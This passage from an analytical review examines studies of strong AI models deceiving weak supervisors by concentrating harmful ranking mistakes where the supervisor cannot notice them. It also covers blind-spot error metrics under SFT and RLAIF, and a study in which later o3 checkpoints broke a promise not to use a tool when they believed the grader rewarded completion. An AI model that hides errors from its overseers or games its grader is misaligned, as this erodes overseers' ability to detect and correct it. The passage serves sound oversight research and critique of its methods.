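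The researchers measure what the student knows by the confidence of the ceiling model, which learned from correct labels. "The student knows this pair" therefore means that it could have learned to rank the pair confidently from good supervision. The student that learned from weak labels may not be able to do so.

This sorts the test pairs into four regions. If a student has to lose some accuracy, Yang and colleagues would want it to lose it in this order:

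1. Pairs that neither model knows, where mistakes are hardest to avoid.
2. Pairs that only the weak model knows, where the student is unsure and the weak model can notice its mistakes.
3. Pairs that both models know, where the weak model can also notice.
4. Pairs that only the student knows. These are the main benefit of training a strong model on weak labels, and the weak model can't check them.

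### Adding a goal that conflicts with harmlessness

To make the student lose some accuracy, the researchers trained three versions of it. The "no conflict" version learned only from the weak labels. The "implicit conflict" version also learned from 4,000 human-labelled pairs in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The "explicit conflict" version learned from the weak labels with an extra loss that pushed it towards the harmful response whenever it already ranked a pair wrongly.

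For reward models, the loss in the explicit version is

L = CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, 0), with the second term present only when f < 0.5

Here f is the student's confidence in the correct response, f_w is the weak model's, CE is the cross-entropy loss from before, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments.

The conflict tax is the set of test pairs that the no-conflict student ranks correctly and the conflicted student ranks wrongly. The deception score is the share of those pairs that fall in the region only the student knows:

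deception score = (newly wrong pairs that only the student knows) / (all newly wrong pairs)

The table shows an invented case.

| Who knows the pair | Test pairs | Right without the conflict | Newly wrong with it | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2,000 | 1,980 | 20 | 1% |
| Only the weak model | 200 | 180 | 20 | 11% |
| Only the student | 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 11% |
| Neither | 800 | 480 | 70 | 15% |
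| All pairs | 4,000 | 3,440 | 200 | 6% |

The deception score is 90/200, or 0.45. The region holds 1,000 of the 4,000 pairs, so the score would be about 0.25 if the new mistakes had fallen at random. But this student lost a larger share of the pairs that neither model knows, which is where Yang and colleagues would want the losses to come first. The score is high because the student lost almost none of the pairs both models know, which are probably the easy ones.

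A score therefore means little without the size of the region. If the region held 40% of the test pairs, a score of 0.2 would mean the student had made fewer new mistakes there than chance would predict. Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as evidence of deception because they think no losses should occur in this region. This standard is demanding, since a student that lost accuracy at random would also fail it.

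The deception score also leaves out the 70 newly wrong pairs in the table that neither model knows, which are part of the practical problem. The weak model knows only 40 of the 200 newly wrong pairs, so a developer who used it to look for damage could expect to miss most of the other 160, which include these 70.

### What the experiments found

In the reward-model experiments, students usually ranked harmlessness better than their weak supervisors, and some did so even with a conflicting goal. The deception scores were all around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when GPT-2-Base, the smallest model, was the supervisor. Scores were higher for more capable students and lower for better supervisors, with the other model held fixed.

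Yang and colleagues suggest that the student can infer the limits of its supervisor's knowledge from the labels, which were probabilities in these experiments. To test a case where it can't, they switched to preference optimization, which trains the student only on which response the judge preferred. The scores showed the same pattern with SimPO and with DPO.

In the preference experiments with SimPO, students supervised by the two smallest GPT-2 models were worse than their supervisors at ranking harmlessness, and better supervisors didn't reliably fix this. So in several cases there was little weak-to-strong improvement for a conflicting goal to undo.

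Further tests with SimPO support the same conclusion. Llama-3-70B scored higher than Llama-3-8B, and a comparison of Llama-3-8B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B suggested that capability matters, not just size. Scores fell when the researchers halved the strength of the explicit conflict. Setting the confidence threshold to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85 changed individual scores slightly but not the overall pattern.

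One small experiment comes a little closer to refusals. It used questions that have no answer, with GPT-4 responses as preferred and Llama-2-13B-Chat responses as rejected. An honest model should decline such questions, but training for helpfulness pushes a model to answer them. The researchers used GPT-2 models, 400 pairs for each of the three sets, and 2,000 helpfulness pairs as the conflicting goal. The students again made new mistakes on cases where they were competent and their supervisors were not. However, the experiment concerned declining for lack of knowledge, not for safety, and it again tested how models ranked responses.

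All of these results come from single training runs, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the cost of the experiments, so the trend across many pairs of models is more reliable than any one score.

### Weakly held answers are the first to go

A conflicting goal could produce a high deception score even if it pushed the student by the same amount on every pair. It would flip the pairs that the student only just got right, and weak supervision creates many of those outside the weak model's knowledge.

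The researchers' example fits this account. A user asks for ways to steal electricity from a utility company. One response lists methods, and the other suggests assistance programmes and legal ways to cut costs. GPT-2, the weak model, gives the safe response a confidence of 0.43, so it picks the wrong one. The Mistral-7B ceiling model gives the safe response 0.99. The Mistral student trained only on GPT-2's labels gives it 0.53, and adding helpfulness data lowers this to 0.30.

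The added goal made the student get this pair wrong, but the student had already lost almost all of its confidence before the goal was added. In log-odds, the scale on which a reward model's scores add up, weak supervision lowered the student's confidence by about 4.5 and the conflict lowered it by about 1. The same fall of 1 would take a pair from 0.90 to 0.77, and the student would still rank it correctly. So a student that knew nothing about what its supervisor knows would get the electricity question wrong and the easier one right.

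To rule this out, we would need to compare pairs on which the no-conflict student was equally confident and see whether the ones unknown to the weak model flip more often. Yang and colleagues plot the weak model's and the ceiling model's confidence for each pair, but not the no-conflict student's.

### A loss that makes mistakes stick

The explicit conflict has a further problem, which follows from its formula. Suppose the student has slipped below 0.5 on a training pair, so that the extra loss applies. The loss on that pair is then lowest at

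f = f_w / (1 + α)

With α = 0.5 and a weak model that is 90% confident in the correct answer, the loss is lowest when the student's confidence in that answer is 0.60, so a student that starts out wrong recovers. If the weak model is only 60% confident, the loss is lowest at 0.40 and the student stays wrong. The student recovers only when f_w is above 0.75, which is also the threshold at which Yang and colleagues say the weak model "knows" the pair. This loss therefore tends to correct mistakes where the weak model "knows" and preserve them where it doesn't, even if the student has not learned its supervisor's limits.

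Real training won't follow the formula closely. The student sees each pair once, and the deception score comes from different pairs, so the effect has to carry over from the training pairs to similar ones. The formula also can't explain the implicit conflict, which has no extra loss term. But a version of it applies to preference optimization with an explicit conflict, where the extra loss has half the weight of the weak model's verdict. A correct verdict therefore outweighs the extra loss, and a wrong one adds to it.

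### Wrong labels and a growing region

By definition, the weak model doesn't know any pair that it ranks wrongly. A student that simply copies its supervisor's errors will therefore make all of those mistakes in the two of the four regions that the weak model doesn't know, and the better the student, the more of those pairs will count as ones the student "knows". *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes Yang and colleagues' finding in roughly these terms, as strong models overfitting to their supervisors' noisy labels. Osooli and colleagues count a student's confident mistakes only where the weak model is close to undecided, so their narrower measure leaves out mistakes that the weak model also made confidently.

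Yang and colleagues looked for deception without a conflicting goal. Among the pairs that the ceiling model ranks correctly and the no-conflict student ranks wrongly, they measured the share that fell in the region only the student knows. Most of these shares were well above zero and rose with the gap between student and supervisor, though they were lower than with a conflict. The researchers write that they can't fully separate active deception from the effect of more wrong labels falling in the region the stronger student knows. They therefore rely on the experiments with a conflicting goal, where the baseline is the no-conflict student, which learned from the same weak labels.

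That baseline helps but doesn't remove the effect of the labels. The student that ranked the electricity question correctly at 0.53 was still closer to a mistake because its supervisor had been wrong about similar questions.

The deception score could also rise with capability simply because a more capable student knows more pairs, so more of its mistakes fall among them, whatever their cause. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor and found that the score rose faster than the region's share of the test pairs, particularly with the explicit conflict. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

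Whether this answers the objection depends on how one measures the rise. Suppose that new mistakes happen only on the 1,800 pairs in the table that the weak model doesn't know, and are spread among them at random. A student that knows 1,000 of those pairs gets a deception score of 0.56, and a better student that knows 1,500 gets 0.83. The score rises by 28 percentage points while the region grows only from 25% to 37.5% of all pairs, even though the two students behave identically. In proportional terms, the score and the region both grow by half, so a score that grew proportionally faster than the region would be harder to explain this way.

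### Intent, and what counts as a mistake

In the abstract of the ICLR 2025 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues ask whether strong models "might deliberately make mistakes" that their supervisors can't notice. To show that they do, an experiment would need evidence that the student represents its supervisor's limits and uses that information. These experiments measure only where the mistakes occur. The researchers also imposed the conflict themselves, and in its explicit version they directly rewarded harmful choices, so a fall in harmlessness was expected.

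*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a broader criticism of research on AI "scheming", the idea that models secretly pursue goals of their own. It compares the field to the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, and objects to its reliance on anecdotes and to studies without hypotheses or control conditions. Yang and colleagues do better in several ways, with a no-conflict control, many pairs of models and a measure they defined before interpreting each case. But they lack a control that separates deliberate concealment from ordinary loss of accuracy on hard cases.

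They distinguish their finding from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by excelling at something the judge can measure, such as format, while neglecting something it can't. They compare cases the supervisor can judge competently with cases it can't, all within the single goal of harmlessness. The distinction is fair, but it concerns what the researchers measured rather than why the student made its mistakes.

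The measure is also weak evidence about refusals, because Yang and colleagues checked which of two existing responses a student favoured, not what it wrote. The student that preferred the list of ways to steal electricity might never have produced such a list. Experiments by Yao and colleagues also showed that CAI-Harmless is easy even for tiny models, so a pair that GPT-2 doesn't know may differ from the others more in style than in how much knowledge it takes to see the harm.

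Ranking by harmlessness alone can also count an improvement as a mistake. If the less harmful response in a pair is a needless refusal, a student that learns from helpfulness data to prefer the useful answer has become better at deciding when to refuse. That change would still count as a loss in the conflict tax, and it would also count towards the deception score if the ceiling model had confidently favoured the refusal and the weak model hadn't.

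### Comparison with the selection model

The toy model of training on winners predicts a similar pattern without any conflicting goal, because a student gets worse wherever its judge is worse than chance. The region that Yang and colleagues call unknown to the weak model includes both right and wrong verdicts, since a confidence of 0.6 gives the right verdict and 0.4 gives the wrong one. The toy model predicts that the student gets worse on the pairs with wrong verdicts. Splitting the region at 0.5 would test this, but the published scores are for the whole region.

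The toy model also doesn't predict that stronger students lose more. With a judge that is right 30% of the time, a student that responds well 60% of the time loses 9.6 percentage points in one round, while a student that responds well 90% of the time loses 3.6. This is consistent with the rising deception scores, because the score measures where the losses fall, not how large they are. A student can therefore have a higher score and still have become less harmful overall.

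### Filtering the labels did not help

Yang and colleagues found that deception scores did not improve when they removed the weak model's mistakes from the labels. Removing them should have helped if students learn their supervisors' limits from those mistakes. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the weak model gave the correct response a confidence of at least 0.75, and used SimPO to train students on those pairs. They also cut the helpfulness data to the same number of pairs.

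This is the best evidence that copied mistakes don't explain everything, because the filtered labels contained none. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student may infer what its supervisor is good at from the kinds of examples that remain in the data. Filtering isn't a practical remedy, since it requires the correct labels.

A plainer explanation is that the filter removed every training pair of the kind the weak model finds hard. The student then had no harmlessness training on those cases, while the helpfulness data still pushed it toward complying. That alone would lead it to make most of its new mistakes there. The deception score also can't show whether filtering reduced the total damage. If the student in the invented table made half as many new mistakes in every region, its score would still be 0.45.

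The researchers also tried giving uncertain labels less weight instead of discarding them. In the reward-model experiments with the implicit conflict, they multiplied the loss on each pair by the confidence weight |2f_w − 1|, which lowered the deception scores only a little. Afzali and colleagues later used the same weight with DPO and got better students on average. The two results are compatible, because a student can improve overall without changing where its remaining mistakes fall.

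### An intermediate model helped somewhat

The more successful remedy, called bootstrapping, goes from weak to strong in two steps. The weak model labels data for a mid-sized model, which then labels data for Mistral-7B. The conflicting goal appears only in the last step. Yang and colleagues tried every available model between each weak model and Mistral. With an intermediate supervisor, Mistral ranked harmlessness more accurately and had consistently lower deception scores, which were still calculated against the original weak model.

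Yang and colleagues argue that the intermediate model is competent on some cases where the weak model isn't, which makes it harder for the student to deceive on those cases. But better labels would also improve the behavior of a student that wasn't deceiving anyone. If the intermediate model had labeled the electricity question correctly, the student might have started from 0.8 instead of 0.53, and the same push from the helpfulness data would have left it at about 0.60.

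The gain was partial. Bootstrapping needs a usable model at each step, and the intermediate model has to improve on its own weak supervisor. Students usually improved on their supervisors when they were reward models, but not when they learned by SimPO.

A more recent approach uses weak labels selectively. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate whether the strong model already knows the answer, and the student learns from a weak label only when it seems to need one. This beat existing methods in the paper's tests. In principle, it protects the pairs that only the student knows, because the student would ignore the weak labels on them. According to the paper, however, the classifier may be less reliable if strong models deceive weak ones. The approach also removes supervision where the student is most confident, so a student that was confidently wrong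 about when to refuse would not be corrected.

### Later training stages sided more with the grader

A different kind of experiment gives better evidence that a student can respond to what its judge rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. For one experiment, the researchers made two copies each of the earliest and latest versions and trained them further on invented documents. One copy of each version was trained on documents in which the automated grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

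The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only with a certain tool, and required them to promise not to use it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. A separate experiment tested all four versions with invented documents about coding style. In these documents, the grader might prefer double quotation marks while users or leadership preferred single ones. On average across 14 coding tests, the models followed the grader's supposed preference more as training went on. How they chose between the other parties changed much less.

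Changing only the documents changed the behaviour, so this is a more direct test than counting where mistakes fall. It still differs from the case that worried Yang and colleagues, because the documents described what the grader rewarded, not what it failed to understand, and no weak model supervised a stronger one. The result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, none of which involved refusals. But a model that keeps its promises only when it believes the grader rewards honesty could plausibly learn to refuse only the requests it believes its judge would recognise as harmful.

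## Which training leaves more errors where the judge is unsure?

Yang and colleagues used their deception score to locate a student's mistakes, but they did not compare imitation with reinforcement learning. Osooli and colleagues made that comparison on harmlessness data. Students trained by imitation made far fewer confident mistakes in the weak model's blind spots than students trained by reinforcement learning. However, the imitation students ranked responses no better than chance and scored well mainly by being unsure, which weakens the evidence for imitation.

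### Two ways to train each model

Osooli and colleagues took 15,000 response pairs from the harmless part of HH-RLHF and 15,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, and split each collection into three sets of 5,000. They trained the weak model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on human preferences from the first set, using either SFT on the preferred responses or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward model and PPO. They then prompted it to pick the better response in each pair of the second set.

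The student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned from those picks. Under SFT, it learned to imitate the picked responses, which the weak model had selected but not written. Under reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a second reward model learned to reproduce the picks, and PPO trained the student to score well on that model. Combining the weak model's training methods with the student's gives four pipelines per dataset. For example, SFT⇒RLAIF means a weak model trained by SFT and a student trained by RLAIF.

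### Counting confident mistakes in the blind spot

The third set, with human labels, was for testing. A model's confidence in a pair again comes from the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. Here it measures confidence in the response people preferred, so anything below 0.5 is an error. For a threshold τ,

blind-spot score = (errors where the student's confidence is below 0.5 − τ and the weak model's is within τ of 0.5) / (all the student's errors)

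At τ = 0.25, an error counts if the student's confidence in the better response is below 0.25 and the weak model's is between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose the student's averages are −2.0 for the better response and −0.8 for the worse one. Its confidence is then 0.23, which is a confident mistake. If the weak model's averages are −1.5 and −1.4, its confidence is 0.48 and the error counts. If they are −2.1 and −0.8, its confidence is 0.21 and the error doesn't count, because the weak model made the same confident mistake. A broader version of the score includes such shared mistakes.

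This score doesn't require a ceiling model or a conflicting goal, unlike the deception score. The table shows the results at τ = 0.25, averaged over three runs.

| Weak model ⇒ student | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT⇒SFT | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SFT⇒RLAIF | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| RLHF⇒SFT | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| RLHF⇒RLAIF | 0.457 | 0.073 |

The SFT student always scored lower than the RLAIF student with the same weak model and dataset. It never scored higher at the five other thresholds tested, from 0.10 to 0.49. The largest gap was on PKU-SafeRLHF with the RLHF-trained weak model, where the RLAIF student made about 1,070 confident blind-spot errors and the SFT student made about 15.

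### Spread of confidence as a warning sign

Of the quantities Osooli and colleagues compared, the variance of the student's confidence tracked the blind-spot score most closely. Across the eight combinations of pipeline and dataset, its rank correlation with the score was 0.929, and it was still 0.893 without the extreme RLHF⇒RLAIF result. They suggest using this variance as an early warning. A developer can measure it without knowing which answers are right.

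Some of this correlation is built into the score, because a student with more extreme confidences makes more extreme errors unless it is unusually accurate. An error counts at τ = 0.25 only if the student's confidence is below 0.25, so a student whose confidence always stays between 0.25 and 0.75 scores zero however many pairs it gets wrong. The broader score, which has the same requirement for the student but a looser one for the weak model, ranked the eight settings in the same order as the variance did.

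The researchers also derived a limit on the student's error. In the notation used for Charikar and colleagues' theorem, it is

d(student, truth) ≤ (√d(teacher, truth) + √d(student, teacher))²

If the teacher's error is 0.04 and the misfit is 0.01, the new limit allows a student error of up to 0.09, whereas Charikar and colleagues' theorem guarantees 0.03 or less. The new limit makes no assumptions about the student, so it must cover the case where every disagreement with the teacher is a mistake. The limit's rank correlation with the blind-spot score was 0.833, but that figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no true scores and instead used the weak model's own confidence in the human-preferred response.

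### Why the two datasets disagree

When the students were trained with RLAIF, the RLHF-trained weak model led to the worse blind-spot score on PKU-SafeRLHF and the better one on HH-RLHF. Osooli and colleagues conclude that the way a weak model learns changes where it is unsure, and the broader score helps show how.

On HH-RLHF, 30.0% of the RLHF⇒RLAIF student's errors were confident mistakes by the broader measure, compared with 23.8% for SFT⇒RLAIF, even though the RLHF⇒RLAIF student had the lower blind-spot score. The blind-spot score excludes mistakes where the weak model was also confidently wrong. These made up about three-quarters of the RLHF⇒RLAIF student's confident mistakes, but only about a third of the SFT⇒RLAIF student's.

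The weak models' confidences fit this explanation. On HH-RLHF, their standard deviation was about 0.16 for the SFT-trained weak model and 0.22 for the RLHF-trained one, so the RLHF-trained model had fewer pairs in its unsure band. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the standard deviations were nearly the same (0.12 and 0.13), and almost all of the student's confident mistakes fell inside the unsure band.

A weak model can therefore improve its student's blind-spot score by becoming confidently wrong. A developer who compared judges by this score alone could choose the worse one.

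### Every student ranked close to chance

The study's supplement lists the number of errors each student made on the 5,000 test pairs. Random guessing would produce about 2,500 errors, give or take 35. The table also includes the standard deviation of each student's confidence, calculated from the published variances.

| Weak model ⇒ student | PKU-SafeRLHF: errors | PKU-SafeRLHF: spread | HH-RLHF: errors | HH-RLHF: spread |
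|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT⇒SFT | 2,494 | 0.12 | 2,491 | 0.16 |
| SFT⇒RLAIF | 2,513 | 0.13 | 2,802 | 0.20 |
| RLHF⇒SFT | 2,498 | 0.12 | 2,500 | 0.16 |
| RLHF⇒RLAIF | 2,339 | 0.30 | 2,722 | 0.22 |

All four SFT students were right almost exactly half the time. The only student clearly better than chance, at 53.2%, also had the worst blind-spot score. On HH-RLHF, the RLAIF students were clearly worse than chance, at 44.0% and 45.6%.

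We can't tell from the study whether any student surpassed its judge, because it doesn't report the judge's accuracy. One published figure suggests that the judge was also near chance. The researchers measured the judge's confidence in each pair twice, once in the response people preferred and once in the response the judge picked. The two numbers are equal when the pick agrees with the human label and sum to 1 when it doesn't. Their covariance divided by the variance is therefore roughly the share of picks that agree minus the share that disagree. This ratio lies between −0.03 and 0.04, which implies agreement of about 49% to 52%. The estimate is rough because it gives more weight to pairs where the judge's confidence was extreme.

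In the toy model of training on winners, the student learns nothing from a judge with 50% accuracy. Small models can do much better on these datasets, as Le and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter judge did, so the problem may lie in the prompt used to get the weak model's choices or in that model's earlier training.

### Ranking by probability is a poor test

The way the researchers tested the students may also explain the near-chance results. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often well-known chat models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most did so less than 60% of the time on common preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. On one dataset, four models scored 53% or 54% when compared by average log-probability per token, the measure that Osooli and colleagues use. With perfect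 training, they would typically have scored between 73% and 98%, depending on the model.

The starting model's own sense of which text is likely gets in the way. By the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, training reverses a wrong ranking only if

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) > β · c

where c is the log of how many times likelier the starting model found the rejected response. Suppose both responses are 100 tokens long and the starting model's average log-probability is 0.2 higher for the rejected one. Then c = 20, and with β = 0.1 the preferred response needs a reward lead of more than two points, which means a judge that favours it at least 88% of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings by the point where it did best on held-out data.

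A model's ranking accuracy can also be a poor guide to the quality of its responses. Early in DPO training, the model's ranking accuracy and the rate at which GPT-4 preferred its responses rose together. Once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, ranking kept improving while the responses got worse. The RLAIF students in Osooli and colleagues' study might therefore write better or worse responses than their rankings suggest.

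Both Llama models were also instruction-tuned before the experiment, so they probably refused many harmful requests already. Without the student's starting scores, it is unclear what either kind of training improved or made worse.

### Are the copying students safe or undecided?

A separate table in the supplement lists the spread of each student's confidence over the test pairs, and it seems to contradict the explanation based on spread. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the spread is 0.291 for SFT⇒SFT and 0.117 for RLHF⇒RLAIF, which would mean that the student trained by imitation has the more extreme confidence scores.

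The error counts rule this out. The RLHF⇒RLAIF student made at least 898 errors with a confidence below 0.2, and its average confidence was 0.502. Those errors would produce a standard deviation of at least 0.128 even if every other pair had exactly the average confidence. The table's rows appear to be in reverse order within each dataset. When reversed, all eight match the spreads calculated from the published variances to within 0.01. Osooli and colleagues warn that the two measures aren't directly comparable, but a match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence.

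The SFT students were the undecided ones, and a plausible reason is their loss function. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. The probability of the rejected responses also rose, to a similar level and sometimes above that of the preferred ones. The SFT loss has no term that lowers the probability of the rejected response, and the two responses to a request share a topic and a conversational style, so learning to copy one makes both more likely and the confidence stays near 0.5.

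A student can get a low blind-spot score by keeping its confidence near 0.5, without having learned anything about harm. Suppose two students each get half of the pairs wrong, one with confidences of 0.45 and 0.55 and the other with 0.1 and 0.9. If the weak model is unsure about every pair, the first student scores 0 and the second scores 1, though both are equally bad at ranking. Osooli and colleagues suggest that future work could penalise widely spread confidence during training, but that might only produce more students like the first one.

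A confidence near 0.5 means the student is nearly undecided only in its per-token average. A confidence of 0.45 corresponds to a log-probability gap of 0.2 per token, which over two 100-token responses makes one about 485 million times as likely as the other. A student could therefore have a middling confidence on every pair and still refuse, or comply, almost every time.

### An experiment that would tell

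The easiest test is to multiply each existing student's log-probability gaps by a constant, chosen so that all the students have the same spread of confidence, and recalculate the blind-spot scores. A gap of −0.4 gives a confidence of 0.40; multiplied by 3, it gives 0.23 and becomes a confident mistake. The sign of each gap stays the same, so no ranking changes. If the SFT students then score as badly as the RLAIF students, their advantage came only from lower confidence. I expect this result on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the weak model was unsure about most pairs and the SFT students made about as many errors as the others.

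The test also needs a better way to find the blind spots. The weak model labelled pairs by answering a prompt, but the researchers judged its uncertainty from the probabilities of the two responses. The model could have been sure of its answer on a pair where those probabilities were nearly equal. Recording the probability it gave to its chosen answer would be better, although a model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right.

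In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether its label is correct, then keep only the labels rated most likely to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, they used a 1-billion-parameter model to supervise a 13-billion-parameter student, which scored 73.8% before training and 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels. Training on the labels in which the weak model was most confident gave only 75.1%, while training on those the network selected gave 80.9%, close to the 81.2% from correct labels. The method worked across different sets of questions in the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. The paper does not test it on harmlessness, so a developer would first need human-labelled pairs to check that it finds a judge's errors there.

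Once the blind spots are marked, each student and the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct should respond several times to each of a set of requests that fall in them, including harmless requests that look dangerous. If a student trained by imitation has become safer, it would refuse the harmful requests more often than the original model without refusing more of the harmless ones. If it is only undecided, it would sometimes refuse and sometimes comply with the same request, or behave much as it did before training.
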